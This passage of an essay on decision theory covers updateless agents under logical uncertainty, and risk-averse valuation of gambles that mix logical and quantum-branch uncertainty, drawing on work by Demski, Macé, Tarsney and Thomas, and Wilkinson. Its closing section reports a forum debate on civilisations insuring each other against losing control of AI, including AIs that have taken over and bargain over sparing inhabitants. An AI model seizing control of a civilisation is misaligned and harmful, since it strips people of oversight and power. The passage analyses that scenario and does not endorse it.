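The agent thus updates on exactly the information that Omega takes into account in its prediction. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for calculations, so that an agent acts on its latest mathematical knowledge unless it has a specific reason not to. They have not yet shown how to achieve this. An updateless agent needs a list of the observations it might make, and it isn't obvious what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking. One option is to treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, but a sentence listing all its later beliefs is too long for its earlier self to have assigned it a probability. Demski and colleagues describe a possible repair by Sam Eisenstat, but the further conditions they suggest are still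 conjectures.

Another approach is to set a time limit. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines that Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. At the original odds, each payment is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks it has lost $10,000. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish paying by then, and more so if a digit of pi replaced the coin.

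Demski considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning. The agent acts on beliefs it held at an earlier time, and this earlier time moves forward without limit. For example, it might act in week t on its beliefs from week t/2. If it computes the digit in week 10, it keeps paying until week 20. In week 1,000 it would still pay in a mugging over a new digit it had computed the week before, because it would be using its beliefs from week 500. The rule therefore keeps most of the benefit of commitment while ensuring that no early mistake lasts forever. Demski does not fully endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

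The obvious objection is that this agent is dynamically inconsistent. It expects to stop paying in week 20, but by its original odds each further week of paying would be worth $4,950, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski replies that this reason is only as strong as the original odds are reliable. In 2024 he said he knew of no proof that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified. Demski and colleagues have since sketched such proofs for agents whose rewards depend on their actions, not their reasoning, but they do not extend the proofs to logical uncertainty.

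Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, replaces the time limit with a bargain between the hypotheses the agent started with. By default, the agent does what an agent that updates in the ordinary way would do. It departs from this only if the expected gain is positive under every hypothesis, and it chooses the policy with the largest product of those gains. In a single mugging over a digit, paying gains $10,000 under "odd" and loses $100 under "even", so the agent refuses. If Omega adds a second mugging with the parities reversed, paying in both gains $9,900 under either hypothesis, so the agent pays.

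Demski's example is a machine that gives even odds to two hypotheses about human values. People want either rainbows or puppies, and the machine will soon find out which. Making rainbows in one world is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, and making puppies in one world is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis. If these values also hold in the world where the other hypothesis is true, an ordinary updateless machine always makes rainbows, which is worth 100 on average, while following the evidence is worth 95. Under the bargaining rule, the machine follows the evidence, because making only rainbows is worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis. A critic replied that if both hypotheses really give all worlds equal weight, it doesn't matter which world is actual, and the machine should make rainbows because they are easier to make. The rule also breaks down if any two hypotheses rank outcomes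 in exactly opposite ways. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product of gains is never positive and cannot pick out an improvement for the remaining hypotheses.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish learning that a known possibility is false from discovering a possibility one had never considered. Their agent revises its original odds only after discovering a new possibility, and then follows the policy it would have chosen with the revised odds. They leave logical uncertainty for later work, but the distinction applies to digits too. An agent that had always considered an even digit possible would keep paying after proving that the digit is even. An agent that had never considered that Omega might pick only positions with even digits would revise its odds on realising this, and might stop paying.

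An opponent can take advantage of this open-mindedness. In an example from Macé and colleagues, Alice and a perfect predictor drive towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Alice plans never to swerve, so the predictor should swerve. But if the predictor dares, it will occur to her that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever she does. She loses 10 units of utility in a crash and 1 by swerving, so she should swerve if her revised probability that the predictor is crazy is above 1/10. A sane predictor can foresee this and exploit it by daring. Macé and colleagues prove that no method can both fully protect against such tactics and always choose the best policy by the revised probabilities, and they prefer choosing the best policy.

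## How should gambles that are partly logical and partly indexical be valued?

Most real gambles combine the two kinds of uncertainty. A plan may need a certain theorem to be true and also need someone to have the right idea in time. An expected utility maximiser that cares about the surviving share m can evaluate such a gamble in three steps. For each logical possibility L, it adds up the branch weight in which the good outcome happens. It applies its utility function u to this share, m<sub>L</sub>. Then it averages the results, weighting each by the probability of L:

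V = Σ<sub>L</sub> P(L) × u(m<sub>L</sub>).

A participant in an online discussion described a gamble of this kind. It involves two fixed numbers, A and B, each a million binary digits long. A quantum coin selects A in half the branches and B in the other half, and humanity dies in every branch where the selected number is the product of exactly two primes. For simplicity, we assume that each number independently has a 50% chance of being such a product.

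| Logical possibility | Probability | Surviving share (m) | √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither number is dangerous | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A is dangerous | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.707 |
| Only B is dangerous | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.707 |
| Both are dangerous | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The square-root agent values this gamble at 0.604. It would give 0.5 to a device that used A in every branch, and 0.707 to one that depended only on the photon. An inhabitant who doesn't know which branch she is in has a 50% chance of surviving in all three cases.

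The gamble is exactly half logical, measured by the variance in one inhabitant's survival. Survival is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/4. Differences in m between logical possibilities account for 1/8, and differences between branches within a logical possibility account for the other 1/8. Only the first part is a risk for an agent that counts every branch, because m<sub>L</sub> already averages over the second. If m varies only a little, a concave u lowers the score by roughly half the variance of m times the size of u's second derivative.

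L can be a non-mathematical fact, such as an unknown law of physics that holds in every branch. This law affects m in the same way as an unknown digit of pi, so it also belongs in the outer average.

### Two plans with a 70 percent chance

An essay mentioned earlier compares two plans, each with a 70 percent chance of success. One works only if somebody has a clever idea, and the other only if a theorem is true. The essay favors the first plan, and the square-root agent does too if the idea arrives in branches with exactly 70 percent of the total weight.

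It is unlikely that anyone could know the exact share. Suppose the idea comes in 90 percent of branches if some unknown fact makes the problem easier, and in 50 percent if it does not, with equal probability. The score is then ½√0.9 + ½√0.5, or 0.828, so this much ignorance costs very little. Greater dependence on a shared fact costs more, even though the average share stays at 70 percent:

| Share of branches in which the idea arrives | Score |
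|---|---|
| 70% for certain | 0.837 |
| 90% or 50%, equally likely | 0.828 |
| 92% with probability 3/4, otherwise 4% | 0.769 |
| 100% with probability 7/10, otherwise 0% | 0.700 |

The idea plan is better than the theorem plan in every row except the last. The essay's preference is therefore sound for an agent with concave utility, unless success depends almost entirely on a shared fact.

The essay's advice to leave one's remaining uncertainty indexical also applies within a single plan. Suppose a plan needs a theorem that is true with probability 0.7 and, if it is true, succeeds in 70 percent of branches. The plan scores 0.7 × √0.7, or 0.586. Basing it on a theorem with a probability of 0.8 raises the score to 0.669. Improving its execution instead, so that it succeeds in 80 percent of branches, raises the score only to 0.626. Both changes raise the average share of successful branches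 from 49 to 56 percent, so an agent with linear utility would be indifferent between them.

### Letting quantum randomness decide

The online discussion that included the example of a government's AI policy began with a proposal to split branches on purpose. People would let quantum randomness settle large choices, such as whether a foundation invests in an AI company, so that different branches take different risks. This works only if the choice affects the danger. Choosing the colour of a house this way would also make the branches differ, but the same asteroid or pandemic would threaten all of them.

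Suppose one of two policies is safe and the other is fatal, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. If an agent follows each policy in half the branches, half the branches are sure to survive, whereas following one policy in every branch saves either all of them or none. Splitting the branches is therefore like replacing a digit-triggered doomsday device with a photon-triggered one, and it helps only an agent whose utility is concave in the fraction of branches that survive.

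Splitting lowers the average surviving share once one policy looks better. If the first policy has a 60 percent chance of being the safe one, following it everywhere gives an average surviving share of 60 percent. The square-root agent prefers to use it in 69 percent of the branch weight, which raises its score from 0.6 to 0.721 but lowers the average share to about 54 percent, so each inhabitant's chance of survival falls by about 6 percentage points. The proposal's author accepts a version of this objection, noting that adding randomness makes decisions worse on average when people already know the best option.

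Critics in the discussion also doubted that anyone needs to split branches deliberately. Quantum noise affects how molecules move in cells, including how DNA is shuffled when egg and sperm cells form, so over a few centuries different branches should contain different people who make different decisions. If 30 percent of branches would choose the other policy anyway, m is 0.7 or 0.3, and the score is already 0.692 without a quantum coin, so an even split adds only 0.015.

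The author replied that small accidents may be unlikely to prevent some disasters, just as minor changes to history would probably not have prevented the industrial revolution. The reply is fair, but it limits the proposal to decisions that would otherwise go the same way in nearly every branch. Even for those decisions, the case for using a quantum coin is good only if the options look about equally safe.

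Another participant gave a reason for randomising that does not depend on concave utility. If saving the world takes 500 units of progress, a 1 percent chance of 501 units is better than a certainty of 409. But this gamble helps by raising the average share of worlds saved from 0 to 1 percent, which an ordinary coin would do as well as a quantum one.

### Survivors elsewhere

As an earlier section noted, the square-root agent's preference weakens if it also counts branches that the device does not threaten. Let the endangered population be one unit, and let B units survive elsewhere whatever happens. Utility is now √(B + m), and the two coins compare as follows:

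| Safe units (B) | Indexical coin's advantage | Logical chance of total survival as good as the indexical coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 70.7% |
| 1 | 0.018 | 54.3% |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 50.6% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 50.06% |

A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. With 100 units safe, the choice of coin only moves the total between 100 and 101. (The utility at stake shrinks too, but much more slowly, so the last column is the better measure of the preference.)

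Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove general results of this kind for theories about the value of populations. On some of these theories, each additional life adds less value than the one before. On others, such as average utilitarianism, only the average level of welfare matters. If the population that a choice cannot affect is large enough, many such theories rank options nearly the same way as a theory that adds up a value for each life.

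These results do not require indifference between matched gambles because, as Tarsney and Thomas point out, the original theory may still rank either option slightly higher when the additive theory ranks them equally. The preference for the indexical coin therefore remains, but only as a tie-breaker. With 100 units safe, the square-root agent would choose a logical device with a 50.1 percent chance of saving everyone over the indexical coin.

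The size of B depends on what the agent counts. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If the human population stayed at its present size for another billion years, there would be about 10<sup>17</sup> future people. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total number of these lives would accept a 50.9 percent logical chance in place of the indexical coin. But Tarsney and Thomas also cite an estimate that a civilisation spread across space could support 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Past animals are negligible in comparison, so the agent would again need a 70.7 percent logical chance.

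Life elsewhere could restore the argument. The universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 percent of it should be beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of alien civilisations speculative.

An agent could keep its strong preference by counting only what lies in its causal future, meaning everything its choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who both do this can work against each other. In their example, both want the highest average welfare in their own causal future:

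- Ann first creates either one person at level 0, who dies before Bob's choice takes effect, or one person at level −1, who lives on afterwards.
- Bob then creates either three people at level 5 or one person at level 6.

If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that person and choose the one at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, he will choose the three at 5 to dilute the bad life, which gives her 3.5. So she creates the worse life, although both of them would prefer the person at 0 together with the three at 5. The square-root agent's reversals when it discards branches have the same cause.

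Some utility curves do not straighten as B grows. If utility is −e<sup>−2x</sup>, where x is the total number of surviving units, the agent will give up the indexical coin only for a logical chance of at least 73.1 percent, whatever B is. However, this agent hardly cares about either coin in a large world. With 100 units safe, saving its own world adds less than 10<sup>−86</sup> to its utility, so almost any other concern would outweigh the choice between coins.

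### Many gamblers and one fact

Even without safe survivors, repetition can make a risk-averse agent behave more like a risk-neutral one. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 percent chance of curing 101. The square-root agent prefers the certain cure in a single case. But if it has to choose the same option for a series of independent cases, it prefers the gamble when there are more than 2,540 of them, because the total number of cures is then likely to be close to its average, which is slightly higher for the gamble.

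Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that, under evidential decision theory, it does not matter that few people face the same decision thousands of times. This theory evaluates an act partly by what choosing it reveals about the rest of the world. If the universe is very large, it contains a vast number of people who reason like you and face similar choices, so your taking a gamble is evidence that many of them take it too. If you care about the good they do as much as your own, you are in effect choosing for all of them, and should usually pick the option with the higher average.

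Matched gambles are an exception because their averages are equal. In his paper on the long run, Wilkinson notes that an agent with a concave utility function prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or nothing, however many times the choice is repeated. But as with safe survivors, a small improvement to the logical gamble is enough to reverse the preference. If a thousand worlds each depend on their own digit of pi, the square-root agent needs only about a 50.01 percent chance of survival in each to value the gamble as highly as the guaranteed survival of half of them.

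If infinitely many agents make the choice, utility functions no longer matter in the same way. Wilkinson compares infinite worlds by adding up value over larger and larger regions of space and time. The option with the higher average almost certainly has the larger total eventually, and keeps it as the region grows. If the averages are equal, which total is larger keeps changing, so neither outcome is better by this method.

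The argument holds only if the gambles are sufficiently independent. Wilkinson acknowledges that if a strategy works for you, that may be evidence that it works for others. But he argues that the averaging still works if the correlation between agents' results falls towards zero as the agents get further apart, and he finds this condition plausible.

A critic in an online discussion answered that many results depend on facts that are the same everywhere, such as how hard it is to make AI systems safe, which physical systems are conscious, and whether P equals NP (an unsolved problem about which calculations computers can do quickly). A theorem that is true here is also true in a distant galaxy, so distance does not weaken the correlation between results that depend on it. The critic suggested averaging over the independent gambles separately for each possible answer to the shared questions,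 then combining the averages.

The formula for V follows this procedure. Repetition makes the share m<sub>L</sub> more predictable within each logical possibility, but the share still differs between possibilities. If a million worlds all rely on the theorem plan, the square-root agent still scores it at 0.70, because the plan saves either every world or none. If they rely on the idea plan and each has an independent 70 percent chance, the score is 0.837. The critic still thought Wilkinson's argument gives some reason to be less risk averse, which seems right for gambles that don't depend on one shared fact.

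Shared facts also complicate the argument from survivors elsewhere, because the number of safe units may depend on L. Suppose a problem is either hard for every civilisation or easy for every civilisation, with equal probability. If it is hard, 1 unit survives elsewhere, and if it is easy, 100 units do. Saving our own unit adds 0.414 to the square-root agent's utility in the hard case and 0.050 in the easy case. The agent should therefore value a plan that works only in the hard case about eight times as much as one that works only in the easy case, even though both save the same share on average.

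### Insurance between civilisations

Forum participants debated whether civilisations could insure one another against losing control of AI. Those that kept control would look for civilisations that had lost it but would have given up resources to help them if their positions had been reversed. They would then offer resources to the AIs that had taken over there, in return for sparing some of the inhabitants. The parties could not communicate, so each would have to predict what the other would do.

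In one illustration, successful civilisations spend a millionth of their resources on helping the inhabitants of failed ones. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, and distance and other costs reduce the value of the payments by another factor of a thousand, the inhabitants of a failed civilisation receive about a trillionth of a civilisation's resources. This arrangement appeals even to someone who values every branch equally, because that small share may keep people alive, while a successful civilisation loses little by giving up a millionth of what it has.

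The participant who gave this illustration objected that the failures may be "hypercorrelated". If controlling AI is too hard for humanity and for every similarly placed civilisation, pooling with aliens is little better than pooling with the human branches that have separated over the past 12,000 years. Insurance can move resources between civilisations only within a single logical possibility. If each civilisation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a large pool is almost certain to contain one that can compensate the others. If they all succeed or fail together because of a single shared fact, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none can.

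Another participant replied that an AI might make such bargains without considering the shared fact, much as an updateless agent honours its original odds on a digit of pi. It would then bargain with civilisations according to how likely their success had once seemed, even if that success was logically impossible. This participant guessed that humanity had about a 30 percent chance of surviving through some form of insurance if no method that used fewer resources worked. That estimate depends on AIs honouring odds they know to be wrong, and it is far from clear that they would have a reason to.
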